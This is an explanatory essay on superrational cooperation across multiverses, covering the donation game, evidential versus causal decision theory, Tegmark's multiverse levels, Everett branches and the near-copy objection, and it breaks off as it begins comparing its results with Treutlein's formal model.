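# Everett branches and Tegmark's multiverses as sources of partners for superrational cooperation

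## How agents who never meet can cooperate

In superrational cooperation, agents who cannot talk to, bargain with or punish one another cooperate because they reason alike and so will probably decide alike. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the word "superrational" in a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, extended the idea to agents in parts of reality that cannot affect one another and called the result multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* (2017) uses its later name, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). "Multiverse" here means any reality with very many agents out of each other's reach, including a single infinite space.

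Superrational cooperation across universes requires partners who think enough like us for our choices to be evidence about theirs, but who want different things, since otherwise there is nothing to trade. This combination is unusual, and whether such agents exist depends partly on physics and partly on how reasoning and values are related. Their existence matters only if the mechanism for cooperating works, and that mechanism is easiest to understand in a game that involves no other universes.

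### The donation game

Twenty people receive the same letter. Each must reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without contacting the others. Each C adds $2 to the payoff of every other player, while each D adds $5 to the sender's own. The players care only about their own payoffs, and they all learn from the letter that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

If *k* of the other players cooperate, a cooperator earns $2*k* and a defector earns $2*k* + $5, so defecting pays $5 more whatever the others do. But if all twenty players defect, each earns $5, whereas if all cooperate, each earns 19 × $2 = $38. A player earns the most, $43, by defecting alone and the least, $0, by cooperating alone. A two-player game with this structure is a prisoner's dilemma.

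Causal decision theory (CDT), which evaluates an act only by the effects it causes, recommends defecting. One player's letter has no influence on the other nineteen players, so the probability *r* she assigns to each of them cooperating is the same whether she sends a C or a D. Her expected payoff is therefore 38*r* dollars if she cooperates and 38*r* + 5 dollars if she defects.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you judge an act by what you should expect given that you perform it. P(C|C) is the probability that another player cooperates if you do, and P(C|D) is the probability that she cooperates if you defect. Cooperating is worth 38 × P(C|C) dollars and defecting is worth 38 × P(C|D) + 5, so cooperating is better when the correlation strength between two agents, P(C|C) − P(C|D), is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13. If each of the other players is 80% likely to do whatever you do,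 cooperating is worth $30.40 and defecting $12.60.

Oesterheld argues for this correlation by starting with the extreme case, in which the other nineteen players are exact copies of you in exactly your circumstances. If they decide deterministically, you and your copies must all make the same choice, so you get $38 if you send a C and $5 if you send a D. He then introduces small differences, such as one copy having forgotten a childhood memory or another reading the letter in Arial instead of Times New Roman. The correlation stays strong because these differences don't affect the players' reasoning, and it weakens only as differences begin to do so.

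Hofstadter reached the same conclusion by arguing from shared rationality. A schoolchild who divides 507 by 13 and gets 39 can be confident that a careful child in another county will also get 39, although neither influences the other. Likewise, if the donation game has a rational answer, every rational player will give it, so each need only ask which answer she would prefer everyone to give. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, because outside thought experiments there is no guarantee that all the players are rational.

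A player might hope to exempt himself. Suppose Dennis adopts the rule that everyone except Dennis should cooperate, because he would gain from it. Each of the others has a matching reason to exempt herself, so his reasoning makes it likely that all the players will defect.

### The case for defecting anyway

Defenders of CDT accept the correlation but deny that it matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* considers a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins and calls cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious". On this view, cooperating is a good sign that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so, and a rational agent should pursue good outcomes rather than signs of them.

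The standard test case in this old dispute is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice can't change a past prediction. Evidentialists point out that people who take only the closed box end up rich, and causalists answer that the situation rewards irrationality.

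Evidential reasoning also has a problem case. Suppose gum chewers die of throat abscesses far more often than other people, but only because a certain gene causes both gum chewing and abscesses, while the gum itself protects slightly against them. One should surely chew, but naive evidential reasoning seems to recommend abstaining, because abstaining would be good news about one's genes. Oesterheld gives two replies. First, the gene pushes people towards an act, whereas superrational players are linked by going through the same reasoning, and some decision theories take only the second kind of link into account. Second, evidential decision theory may recommend chewing after all. The gene presumably works by giving people a craving, so refusing gum because of a medical study is little evidence about whether one carries the gene.

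Decision theories other than EDT also support cooperating. According to Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may also be running, recommends cooperation between agents with identical source code, and so do some variants of CDT. Ordinary CDT does not, and it has many adherents. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show that 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, while 31% favoured taking one. Among 48 decision theorists, the split was 73% to 21% (*2020 PhilPapers survey results*). Taking both boxes is only a proxy for accepting CDT, but many philosophers, and most decision theorists, would probably reject superrationality at this first step.

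Causal decision theorists could accept a little of this reasoning. If one of them learned that someone would copy her tonight and make her play against the copies tomorrow, she would want to commit today to cooperating, because her commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. This argument covers only copies who do not yet exist, so it gives her no reason to cooperate with agents who already exist.

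### Why the argument leaves Earth

Hofstadter tried a game of this type on twenty of his friends, with real money and somewhat different payoffs: $57 each if all cooperated, $19 each if all defected, and $95 for a lone defector. He hoped all twenty would cooperate, but only six did. The fourteen defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. The cooperators disappointed him too, because he thought they had the wrong reasons. One flipped a coin, and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector. Knowing that the other players are clever does not seem to be enough to make clever people reason alike.

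Oesterheld agrees that superrationality has little to offer in everyday life, which is why he looks beyond Earth. One reason is that we usually know too much about other people. In one of his stories, a player is about to mail in her decision to cooperate when a postal worker, who has become almost perfect at guessing the replies, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The probability that another player cooperates is now nearly the same whether she cooperates, P(C|C), or defects, P(C|D), so the evidential case for cooperating disappears.

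In prisoner's dilemma experiments by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Oesterheld cites, participants defected 97% of the time when they learned that the other player had defected, 84% when they learned that the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they did not know. Some participants may have treated their own choice as evidence of the other player's, which would produce roughly this pattern, but the usual explanation is that people are being irrational.

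Earth also has few agents, so the direct effects of an act tend to outweigh the evidence it gives about other people's choices. And people who deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish. A strategy like tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move, sustains a great deal of cooperation by purely causal means, so superrationality adds little. Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* contains the fullest earlier treatment that Oesterheld knows of, disagrees. He thinks that people already implicitly take into account the correlations between their own choices and those of others.

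In a multiverse, the agents may be so numerous that even faint correlations between their choices and ours add up. There are no repeated encounters, and nobody can report what the other agents have chosen. They are too far away for us to get evidence that they will defect, but also too far away for direct evidence that they resemble us, so we have to rely on argument to establish the resemblance.

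### A trade between universes

Imagine an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and who lives in a world where very little suffering remains. In Oesterheld's example he can reduce it further, for a gain of 1 unit by his own lights. Or he can build a society whose members live happily, make art and do science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who care about such things. (Comparing units between agents is a hard problem, which the example sets aside.)

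An agent somewhere else cares about art and about how interesting things are. Her world is already full of interesting things, so adding more would achieve little by her values. It is also full of wars, loneliness, blood sports and suffering wild animals, and nobody has tried to do anything about them. She could relieve much of this suffering while giving up little of what she values.

For simplicity, suppose she faces the same payoffs as he does. Each gets 1 if both serve only their own values, and 100 if both serve the other's. Neither can promise anything, and each would do best, with 101, by receiving help and giving none. This is the donation game again, except that the payoffs are measured by each agent's values instead of in money. If the two reason alike, his decision to help makes it more likely that she helps too.

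Nothing passes between the two worlds. Each agent acts only in its own world, and the other benefits only because reality as a whole now contains more of what that other agent cares about. The gains from compromise are what each value system gains when all agents serve one another's values instead of only their own. In this example, they come from diminishing returns, because each agent has nearly exhausted the easy ways of serving one set of values and has not yet used the easy ways of serving another.

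### Help without reciprocity

The mechanism does not require partners who are well placed to help each other, as the suffering reducer and the art lover are. Oesterheld shows why with a ring of six players, each of whom can give $5 to the next player or take $2 for herself. No one can repay the player who gives to her, but if all cooperate, each receives $5, and if all defect, each has $2. A player who treats her choice as evidence considers only whether the player *behind* her is likely to choose as she does. By the same calculation as before, she should cooperate if the correlation between them is above 0.4. The size of the ring does not affect her decision, whereas rewards and punishments would have to pass all the way round the ring and would fail if a single player dropped out.

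The ring can even be cut into a line, in which the first player can receive nothing and the last can help nobody. The reasoning still works if the players do not know their positions, because each probably has someone behind her who could help her. If they do know, cooperation can break down. The first player defects because nobody can help her, the second foresees this and defects too, and so does each later player in turn. Oesterheld proposes that agents follow whatever policy they would have committed to before learning their positions.

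The players don't need to have the same options either. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred, 2024) describes three agents in a ring whose available actions differ. One of them chooses between clapping her hands and doing nothing. If she redescribes this as a choice between giving money and keeping it, all three face the same decision. Real agents in different worlds would have to rely on such redescriptions, and it is an open question how many would arrive at the same one.

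In superrational cooperation, unlike the ordinary kind, an agent should help wherever it does the most good among those who reason superrationally, including those who can never do anything for her. If she follows a rule that excludes the powerless, others are more likely to follow rules that exclude her. She loses nothing by excluding agents who do not reason superrationally. She also has no reason to pretend to help, because a convincing pretence may fool a neighbour into returning a favour, but it indicates only that distant agents are pretending too.

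Superrationality also differs from acausal trade, another proposal for cooperation without contact. In acausal trade, each agent has a model of the other, perhaps from knowing its source code, and adopts a policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. This can create an endless loop, because the first agent must predict the second's choice, which depends on the first's. Researchers have shown that programs can sometimes escape the loop, but predicting another mind in such detail would take a very advanced AI system, and discussions of acausal trade mostly concern such systems. Oesterheld treats superrationality as a special case in which the agents' decisions are correlated because the agents are similar. He thinks humans could act on it now, because an agent need not simulate anyone when her own deliberation is evidence about agents who deliberate as she does.

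### What a partner must be like

Not every distant agent can take part. Oesterheld sets out conditions on the values of possible partners, and together with the correlation itself they come to this:

- **A correlated decision.** The partner must face a choice she sees as similar to ours, and must reason about it in a similar enough way. If she scoffs at superrationality, our cooperation tells us nothing about hers.
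- **Different values.** Agents who already want the same things serve each other's goals by serving their own. In Treutlein's formal model, no trade is possible if agents are certain that all the others share their own values and situation.
- **Concern for distant places.** She must care about how the world goes, and not only about her own experiences or about keeping her own hands clean, and her concern must reach as far as the places where other cooperators live. An egoist gains nothing from what strangers do in another universe.
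- **Values that others can learn.** Someone must be able to form a workable picture of what she wants. The picture need not be perfect, since people help each other all the time without being able to state even their own values in full. Nor must we have it today, if our successors could acquire it and act on it.
- **Values that others can serve, with a net gain.** Oesterheld imagines a species that cares only about its own members, whose bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, and a civilization of mathematicians so good that any theorem we might offer them is one they would have found anyway. We can do little or nothing for either. He also imagines two monarchs in separate universes, each with a hundred tons of steel, one wanting only paperclips and the other only staples. Every ton spent on the other's behalf costs exactly what it yields, so they have no reason to trade. He expects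 such pure conflicts to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals can be served together.

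## Which multiverse theories supply partners

Nobody has found intelligent life beyond Earth, so the case for distant partners rests on theories about parts of reality we cannot observe. Oesterheld surveys five: Everett branches, infinite space, a cyclic universe, eternal inflation, and modal realism, the view that every possible world exists.

In *Parallel Universes* (2003), Max Tegmark sorted multiverse theories into four levels: distant regions of our own space (Level I), other universes produced by inflation (Level II), Everett branches (Level III) and other mathematical structures (Level IV). Oesterheld cites him but does not follow this order. He begins with Everett branches because he finds them one of the easier cases to understand, and the cyclic universe he discusses has no level of its own in Tegmark's scheme. Tegmark points out in *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (2009) that parallel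 universes are a prediction of certain theories rather than a theory themselves, so the case for them is as good as the case for the theory that predicts them.

A multiverse theory can supply two kinds of agents. Near-copies differ from us only in ways that hardly affect their reasoning or values, so they are more likely to decide as we do. Strangers have their own histories and may want quite different things, which makes them more likely to have something to trade.

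| Theory | Level | What exists | Support | Whom it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite space | I | Endless regions with our laws but different starting conditions | Fits observations, which cannot rule out a finite space | Strangers, and near-copies much farther away |
| Eternal inflation | II | Endless "bubbles", perhaps with other constants and particles | About half of polled physicists favour inflation, but fewer a multiverse | Both, plus strangers under other physical laws |
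| Cyclic universe | None | Repeated expansions and collapses | About 8% in polls | Strangers, and near-copies if there are enough cycles |
| Everett branches | III | Every outcome of every quantum event | 11% to 15% in recent polls | Near-copies in recent branches, strangers in old ones |
| Modal realism | IV | Every possible world | Philosophical argument only | Every possible agent |

### Distant space

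Oesterheld considers infinite space the least extraordinary of these ideas. Tegmark also assumes that matter fills space fairly evenly and that starting conditions vary at random from region to region. If so, anything that could have happened here does happen in infinitely many regions.

Measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, fit a flat and infinite space. Matter also looks more even on larger scales. The mass inside a sphere of radius 10²⁵ metres varies by about 1% from place to place, and for a sphere reaching the edge of the observable universe the variation is about 0.001%. Tegmark therefore calls this level uncontroversial. That seems fair for the claim that galaxies continue past our horizon, but infinity is an extrapolation, because observations set only a lower limit on the size of space.

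Tegmark crudely estimates that the nearest identical copy of you is about 10^(10²⁹) metres away. That number is a 1 followed by 10²⁹ zeros, whereas the most distant objects we can see are about 4 × 10²⁶ metres away. He counts the possible arrangements of matter. A region the size of our observable universe has room for about 10¹¹⁵ protons, and each of these slots is either full or empty, which gives 2^(10¹¹⁵) arrangements. An identical region should therefore lie roughly 10^(10¹¹⁵) metres away. Your nearest copy should be much closer than that because a person is much smaller and so has far fewer possible arrangements. The real distance to your copy is probably shorter still than Tegmark's estimate, because planet formation and evolution make people far likelier than randomly shuffling particles would.

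Strangers should be much nearer than near-copies, because nothing about them has to match us. Tegmark thinks that our observable universe probably has at least 10²⁰ habitable planets. If, for illustration, civilizations arise on one habitable planet in 10³⁰, there would be about one civilization in every 10¹⁰ regions the size of our observable universe, and the nearest would be only about 2,000 times as far away as the edge of what we can see. A finite but very large space could therefore hold many strangers and no near-copies. Superrational cooperation would then depend entirely on whether strangers' decisions correlate with ours.

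### Bubbles and cycles

Inflation is a very rapid stretching of space in the first moments of our universe. It would explain why space is so flat, and why parts of the sky that were apparently never in contact have almost the same temperature. In the eternal version, inflation stops in some places, which become bubbles like ours, but continues elsewhere and keeps producing more. Tegmark describes each bubble as infinite, so those that resemble ours would contain both near-copies of us and strangers. Other bubbles may differ in their physical constants, particles or even number of dimensions, although the fundamental equations are the same everywhere.

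At best, a narrow majority of those surveyed favor inflation. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026), an open online poll of physicists, found that 50.8% of 1,675 respondents considered it the best explanation of these early-universe puzzles. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) put the figure at 44% among people attending a conference on black holes.

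However, people can believe in inflation without believing in endless bubbles. Both polls also asked a more directly relevant question, which was why the constants of nature permit life. Among the online respondents, 19.9% chose the explanation that constants vary between universes and observers find themselves only in the universes that suit them, as did 24% at the conference. The most popular answer in both polls was that the constants are brute facts and need no explanation.

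Oesterheld includes a cyclic universe because even a small space could hold many civilizations, one after another, if it kept expanding and collapsing. Tegmark thinks the cycles would arguably be about as diverse as inflationary bubbles. Only about 8% of respondents in each poll chose "a bouncing or cyclic universe" as the best explanation of the early-universe puzzles, and some of them may have meant a single bounce, which would supply far fewer partners.

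### Everett branches

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which can combine several outcomes at once, such as an atom that has decayed and one that has not. When we look, we see only one outcome. The traditional explanation is that measurement makes the wavefunction "collapse" to a single result. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that it never collapses and that all the outcomes occur, each in its own branch. *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (Blackshaw and Franklin 2026) describes the observer as branching too, into several successors who each register one definite outcome. Most supporters explain the branching by decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings almost entirely stops the outcomes from interfering with one another.

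The main unsolved problem for the Everett interpretation is probability. If every outcome is certain to happen in some branch, it is unclear what it means to call one more likely than another. Blackshaw and Franklin describe several proposed answers and say the question is still strongly contested.

Oesterheld reports that tentative polls put support for many-worlds among physicists between 10% and 50%. Recent polls are near the bottom of that range. Gibney's *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (2025) describes a *Nature* survey in which 15% of more than 1,100 researchers favoured many-worlds and 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the standard textbook approach. Polls by Afshordi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues each found 11% support for many-worlds.

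None of these percentages is a good estimate of the probability that Everett was right. Only 7% of the people *Nature* contacted replied, according to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything*. The polls also asked for one favourite, so a physicist who gave many-worlds a one-in-three chance might well have chosen something else. Only 24% of *Nature*'s respondents thought their favourite was correct, while the others considered it merely adequate or useful.

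Branches that split from ours a moment ago contain near-copies of us, while those that split before life began on Earth may contain strangers or nobody. Tegmark argues that if space is infinite, every course of events that occurs in another branch also occurs somewhere in distant space, because the same quantum randomness produces the variety in both. If he is right, someone who accepts infinite space could reject many-worlds without losing any kind of partner.

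### Cooperation for causal decision theorists

Unlike distant space, Everett branches give a reason for some cooperation even under CDT. A causal decision theorist already has reason to commit to cooperating with future copies of herself, and on Everett's view such copies come into being all the time.

Suppose that on Monday Maria commits to cooperating with all later versions of herself, in every branch. Those versions, whether they live on Tuesday or thirty years later, all descend from the Maria who made the commitment, so it can causally influence every one of them. She does not need to foresee each situation they will face, because she can adopt the general policy of doing whatever her Monday self would have committed her to do. Each later Maria then helps the others and can expect their help, without anyone having to treat a choice as evidence.

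Another Maria lives in a branch that split off on Sunday. She may be almost identical to the first and may even make the same commitment at the same hour. But the branches have already separated, so nothing in the first Maria's branch on Monday can affect her. The first Maria's commitment is good evidence about the second Maria's, but evidence of that kind does not count under CDT. The commitment also cannot affect people in branches that split off before Maria was born, or inhabitants of distant galaxies and other bubbles.

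Oesterheld therefore claims only a weaker version of his argument for causal decision theorists. Maria's partners are all her own successors, and how much they could gain from one another depends on how far their values diverge. He also points out that few people should be completely certain of CDT. Someone who gives a rival theory a modest probability has some reason, perhaps a strong one, to cooperate more widely, because in a large universe far more is at stake if the rival theory is right.

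### Strangers under other laws

Theories in which the laws of physics vary supply a wider range of agents, but some would make poor partners. Oesterheld's example is the Namuhs, a species that cares only about its own members. They have art, trade, humour and advanced decision theory, and think about problems like the donation game even more readily than humans do. But we can do nothing for them, however closely their decisions match ours, because no Namuh could live under our laws of physics and simulated Namuhs don't count.

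This difficulty hardly arises if the Namuhs live in distant space or in a branch with our physical constants, because we could then in principle serve their values by creating Namuhs here. It also arises only if their values are unusually rigid, and Oesterheld admits that the example may be a straw man. If the Namuhs cared about all conscious beings but thought that few species were conscious, we could help them as long as humans met their criteria for consciousness.

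Other strangers may not know that we exist. Oesterheld imagines universes with very simple laws, like Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A complete set of universes can be simpler to describe than one complicated member of it, just as "all the whole numbers" is shorter to describe than a particular number with a million digits. People in a complicated universe therefore have a reason to believe in a multiverse. People in a simple universe may find it simplest to assume that only their own universe exists, and so cooperate only with one another.

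Oesterheld thinks we should help them anyway, for the same reason that we should help the powerless. Other agents may be able to serve our values even though we know nothing about theirs, and they are more likely to leave us out if we leave out those who know nothing about us. Less exotic cases have the same structure. Some civilizations may live where life looks much rarer than it is, while others discover neighbours as soon as they build a telescope.

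### When everything possible happens

Modal realism supplies every partner that could exist. The philosopher David Lewis defended it, and Tegmark's Level IV is a mathematical version. Level IV assumes that our world is a mathematical structure and that all mathematical structures exist in the same sense as ours. Tegmark argues that it explains why mathematics is so useful in physics and why our universe obeys these equations and not others. No observation supports it as directly as the microwave background supports a large space, and Oesterheld calls it controversial and says that physicists rarely discuss it.

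If every possible world exists, choice may also be pointless. Whatever we decide, someone relieves a certain misery in one world and nobody relieves it in another, so no act seems better than any other. Oesterheld raises this difficulty in his survey but does not resolve it there.

An infinite space has a milder form of the problem. Everything possible happens there too, but it still seems meaningful to ask how common each outcome is, and our decisions could be evidence about that. The difficulty is in adding up the results. Suppose infinitely many agents decide as you do, and each will gain $10 if all cooperate and $1 if all defect. The total is infinite either way, so by ordinary arithmetic cooperation is no better than defection.

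Philosophers have proposed several repairs:

- **Growing regions.** Add up the value inside a finite region, then let the region expand. If the agents are evenly spread, cooperation is ahead by ten to one at every size. But the region needs a shared space to grow in, which distant galaxies have and separate mathematical structures do not.
- **Weights.** Count each agent for less, the longer the computer program needed to pick that agent out. The sum can then be finite, but the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language.
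- **Larger number systems.** Use hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary ones so that one infinite total can be ten times another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored this approach.

All three can rank cooperation above defection in the example, though none is fully satisfactory. A different proposal is to count only the changes that an act causes. This would remove the reason to cooperate, because we do not cause distant agents to help.

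Infinite populations are a problem for anyone who cares about total value, whether or not they accept superrationality. Oesterheld is unsure whether superrationality makes the problem worse. An ordinary act has finite effects, but a decision correlated with infinitely many others may have a bearing on an infinite amount of value. He expects the eventual solution to preserve most conclusions that hold for finite worlds.

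### Acting as if the world is large

Uncertainty about these theories may matter less than expected. Oesterheld argues that even someone who thinks it only 50% likely that other civilizations exist should act mainly as if they do, because more depends on her decisions if many other agents decide as she does.

Suppose you lose 1 unit, measured by your own values, when you help other value systems. In a large world, your decision to help means you can expect 100 units of help from elsewhere, while in a small world you get nothing back. If the probability of a large world is *p*, the expected gain from helping is 100*p* − 1 units, so helping is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1%. At 50%, the expected gain is 49 units.

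This argument assumes that a benefit counts as much however many other people exist. An average utilitarian, who wants average welfare to be as high as possible, rejects that assumption. Suppose a policy raises everyone's welfare by 1 unit in any civilization that adopts it. If ours is the only civilization, adopting the policy raises the average by 1. If there are a vast number of civilizations of the same size, and one in a thousand decides as we do, the average rises by only 0.001. Adding more civilizations in the same proportion doesn't change that figure. Our decision therefore matters most if the universe is small, and an average utilitarian may have reason to act as though it is.

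## The objection that only near-copies are correlated with us

Superrational cooperation across universes needs partners who reason as we do but have different values, and an obvious objection is that no such agents exist. Oesterheld considers a version in which our decisions correlate only with those of near-copies, who largely share our values and so would promote them even without trade. We would then have nothing to gain from trading with near-copies, and our decisions would be uncorrelated with those of the agents who could benefit us through trade.

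Copies gain from cooperating in the donation game only because each wants money for herself. The twenty players have the same character but separate bank accounts, and any player can add to another's account.

You can't put money in the account of a copy in another universe or cure her headache, and if each of you cares only about your own children, you can't help hers either. You can affect only how much the world as a whole contains of something she cares about, such as art or suffering. But if you want there to be less suffering anywhere, so does she, and each of you already relieves what suffering you can. So you and your copy differ only in wants that neither of you can satisfy for the other.

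### What copies can do for each other

"Nothing to gain" is slightly too strong, because agents with identical values can still face coordination problems, in which the value of one agent's act depends on what the others do. Oesterheld imagines someone who wants a certain theorem to be proved somewhere in the multiverse but doesn't care whether it is proved more than once. If she and all her copies work on it, nearly all of them waste their time, but if each leaves it to the others, nobody finds the proof.

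His main example is Platonia five, adapted from Hofstadter. A trillionaire writes to twenty people, each of whom may send her a telegram. If exactly five do, those five get $1 billion each. Otherwise nobody gets anything. The players can't contact each other or share the prize afterwards. If they all reason alike and each makes a firm choice, either all twenty reply or none do, so they are certain to lose.

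They do better by leaving the choice to chance. If each replies with probability *p*, the probability of exactly five replies is 15,504 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)¹⁵, where 15,504 is the number of ways to pick five people out of twenty. This probability is highest, at about 20%, when *p* is 1/4, which gives each player a 5% chance of a billion dollars.

The players in this story want money for themselves, but the best probability would be the same if all twenty wanted only to get as much money as possible out of the trillionaire. Copies that share a goal can therefore benefit from treating their decisions as correlated.

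A little extra information would help them much more. Suppose the trillionaire numbers the players and prints each player's number on the back of the letter. Before turning it over, each player can decide to reply only if the number is between 1 and 5. If they all do this, they are certain to win. Exact copies could use any five numbers that came to mind, but players who are merely similar need a set that stands out, such as 1 to 5 rather than 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12. Agents in different universes have no numbered list and no shared conventions, so they may be limited to something like the 20%.

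This leaves the objection mostly intact. Coordination helps copies pursue what they already want, but gives them no reason to serve anyone else's values. Copies may not often need to coordinate, either. Oesterheld suspects that most people who care about the multiverse have values that are mostly additive across locations, so a good deed here is worth about the same whatever happens elsewhere.

### The same reasoning with different values

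His more important reply is that correlation doesn't require a near-copy. Decision theories, as currently understood, can be used by a very wide range of minds. An agent who follows evidential decision theory can want anything, and can estimate the relevant probabilities in many ways. A stranger could therefore decide to cooperate for the same reasons we do, while hoping to get something quite different out of it.

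A second argument that we have nobody to trade with doesn't involve copies. Some moral realists hold that any rational agent who investigates morality will eventually accept the moral facts. Using the right decision theory is presumably a large part of being rational, so perhaps all agents who use it end up with the same values, however different their origins.

Oesterheld answers with a donation game for sadists. Twenty people who enjoy torturing others, and care about nothing else, play a game in which the prize is hours with a victim instead of dollars. If the numbers are the same as in the original game, each gets 38 hours if all cooperate and 5 if all defect. Anyone concerned about the victims would want the players to defect, since that means a total of 100 hours of torture instead of 760. But a decision theory is a method for achieving the goals an agent already has, and if the sadists'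 decisions are correlated enough, they achieve theirs best by cooperating. One could invent a "moral decision theory" under which they should defect, but a pure sadist would have no reason to adopt it.

This is an instance of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of reasoning skill can be combined with nearly any final goal. Oesterheld adds that cooperators need not all have found the correct decision theory, because several rival theories support superrationality. He also sees no sign that values converge in practice. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised one of those theories, and Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agree that non-causal considerations matter in decision theory, but their values differ significantly.

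The example of the sadists works well against the claim that decision theory *by itself* leads to morality. It works less well against a realist who thinks that whatever makes a mind good at decision theory also makes it good at ethics, since such a realist can say that minds like the sadists' will be rare. Oesterheld accepts that values and decision theories may be correlated in practice, but he thinks it very unlikely that the correlation is strong enough to make much difference. If he is wrong and values do converge, the mistake would be fairly harmless, since we would have no one to trade with only because everyone who reasoned well would already be working for the same things as us.

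The near-copy objection is harder to dismiss. Because a decision theory is compatible with many kinds of values, a stranger's decision could be correlated with ours, but this doesn't tell us how strong the correlation typically is. The variety that Oesterheld appeals to can even weaken his case, since two agents who both follow evidential decision theory but estimate probabilities differently may disagree about whether cooperation is worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Tomasik agree about decision theory despite having different values, but they belong to the same species and can read the same arguments. Oesterheld acknowledges that it is difficult to draw definitive conclusions while decision theory lacks an agreed formal solution.

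### A billion faint correlations

The argument doesn't require strangers to be strongly correlated with us, however, because there may be so many of them. Suppose that 99.99% of agents in the multiverse have never heard of superrationality and are not correlated with us at all, but that a billion agents remain. If each of those is one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do, we should expect 10 million more cooperators if we cooperate than if we defect.

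Oesterheld distinguishes this reasoning from Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous reward dominates one's decisions. He compares it to a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being blue. Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains many blue ones.

The comparison works only if the chances are mostly independent. Suppose instead that the 1% is the probability that superrationality is sound. If it is sound, all billion agents do as we do, and if it isn't, our choice is no evidence about any of them. The expected number of extra cooperators is still 10 million, but there is a 99% chance of getting none. Someone whose doubts are mainly about decision theory itself is in this position, so the worry about long shots is more reasonable for her.

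The sum also assumes that the correlations are positive. If our cooperation made some agents less likely to cooperate, those agents would cancel out some of the others. Oesterheld finds this implausible. Suppose you think 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered the idea cooperate, and then you learn that one of them, picked at random, cooperates. You would surely raise your estimate slightly.

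The amount of negative correlation in a large group is also limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. More generally, if we count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)). For a billion agents, that lower limit is practically zero.

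That limit still allows the pattern that would most undermine cooperation. Suppose there are two equally large groups with different values. Members of the same group always choose alike, and the two groups always choose differently. The positive correlations within the groups almost exactly balance the negative ones between them, so the average stays within the limit. But nobody in either group could expect the other group to return her help. A simpler and better reason to dismiss this possibility is that strangers have no apparent motive to do the opposite of what we do.

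### What weak correlations cost

Whether ten million extra cooperators decisively answer the objection depends on what else changes when we cooperate. This is easiest to see with two agents.

Suppose each of them can either give the other a benefit *b* or keep a smaller benefit *c* for herself. If you cooperate, you can expect P(C|C) × *b*. If you defect, you can expect P(C|D) × *b* + *c*. Cooperating is better when

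*b* > *c* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)),

that is, when the benefit to the other agent is greater than your own cost divided by the correlation strength. If the decisions are perfectly correlated, any benefit greater than the cost is enough. In Oesterheld's example, each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, so the correlation strength is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. At a correlation strength of 0.01, it must be more than 100 times the cost.

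A 1% effect on each of a billion agents is large in total, but the billion-agent example may not remove this obstacle, because it includes only the agents who may help us. If we cooperate, agents who share our values are also more likely to cooperate, and when they do, they give up gains that *we* care about.

Oesterheld's calculation for many agents leaves out this loss because he assumes, for simplicity, that every agent has different goals and that all their decisions are perfectly correlated. Suppose each of *n* agents can either produce *c* for her own values or give *b* to each of *k* others chosen at random. If all give, each can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb*, so giving is better whenever *kb* is greater than *c*. He asks whether superrational agents would form clusters according to how strongly they are correlated, and says this matters especially if agents with the same values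 are more strongly correlated, but he leaves the question to further research.

A simple extension, which is an illustration and not Oesterheld's own, shows why it matters. Suppose there are two equally common value systems, each with *N* adherents besides you. Each agent can give up *c* by her own values to produce *b* by the other system's values, and everyone cares about the total across all universes. Payoffs are additive, meaning that what one agent contributes doesn't depend on what the others do. Let *s* be the correlation strength between you and agents who share your values, and *x* the correlation strength between you and agents who don't. If you cooperate, then by your own values:

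- you lose *c* directly,
- you can expect to lose *N* × *s* × *c* because more agents with your values give up their own gains,
- you can expect to gain *N* × *x* × *b* because more agents with other values help you.

When *N* is large, your own direct loss is negligible. *N* then appears on both sides and cancels, so cooperating is better when

*b* / *c* > *s* / *x*.

If *s* is 0.5 and *x* is 0.01, the benefit must be more than 50 times the cost, however many agents there are. Suppose there are a billion agents on each side. If you cooperate, you should expect 10 million more strangers to help, but also 500 million more agents to stop pursuing what you both want. If each of those agents gives up 1 unit and each stranger provides 10, you are 400 million units worse off, or 400 billion in a universe a thousand times as large.

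### A check against a formal model

Treutlein's model of cooperation between agents with different values gives the same result. In it, an agent compares what she gains when other types of agent compromise with what she loses when agents of her own type do, weighting each type by how common she thinks it is.

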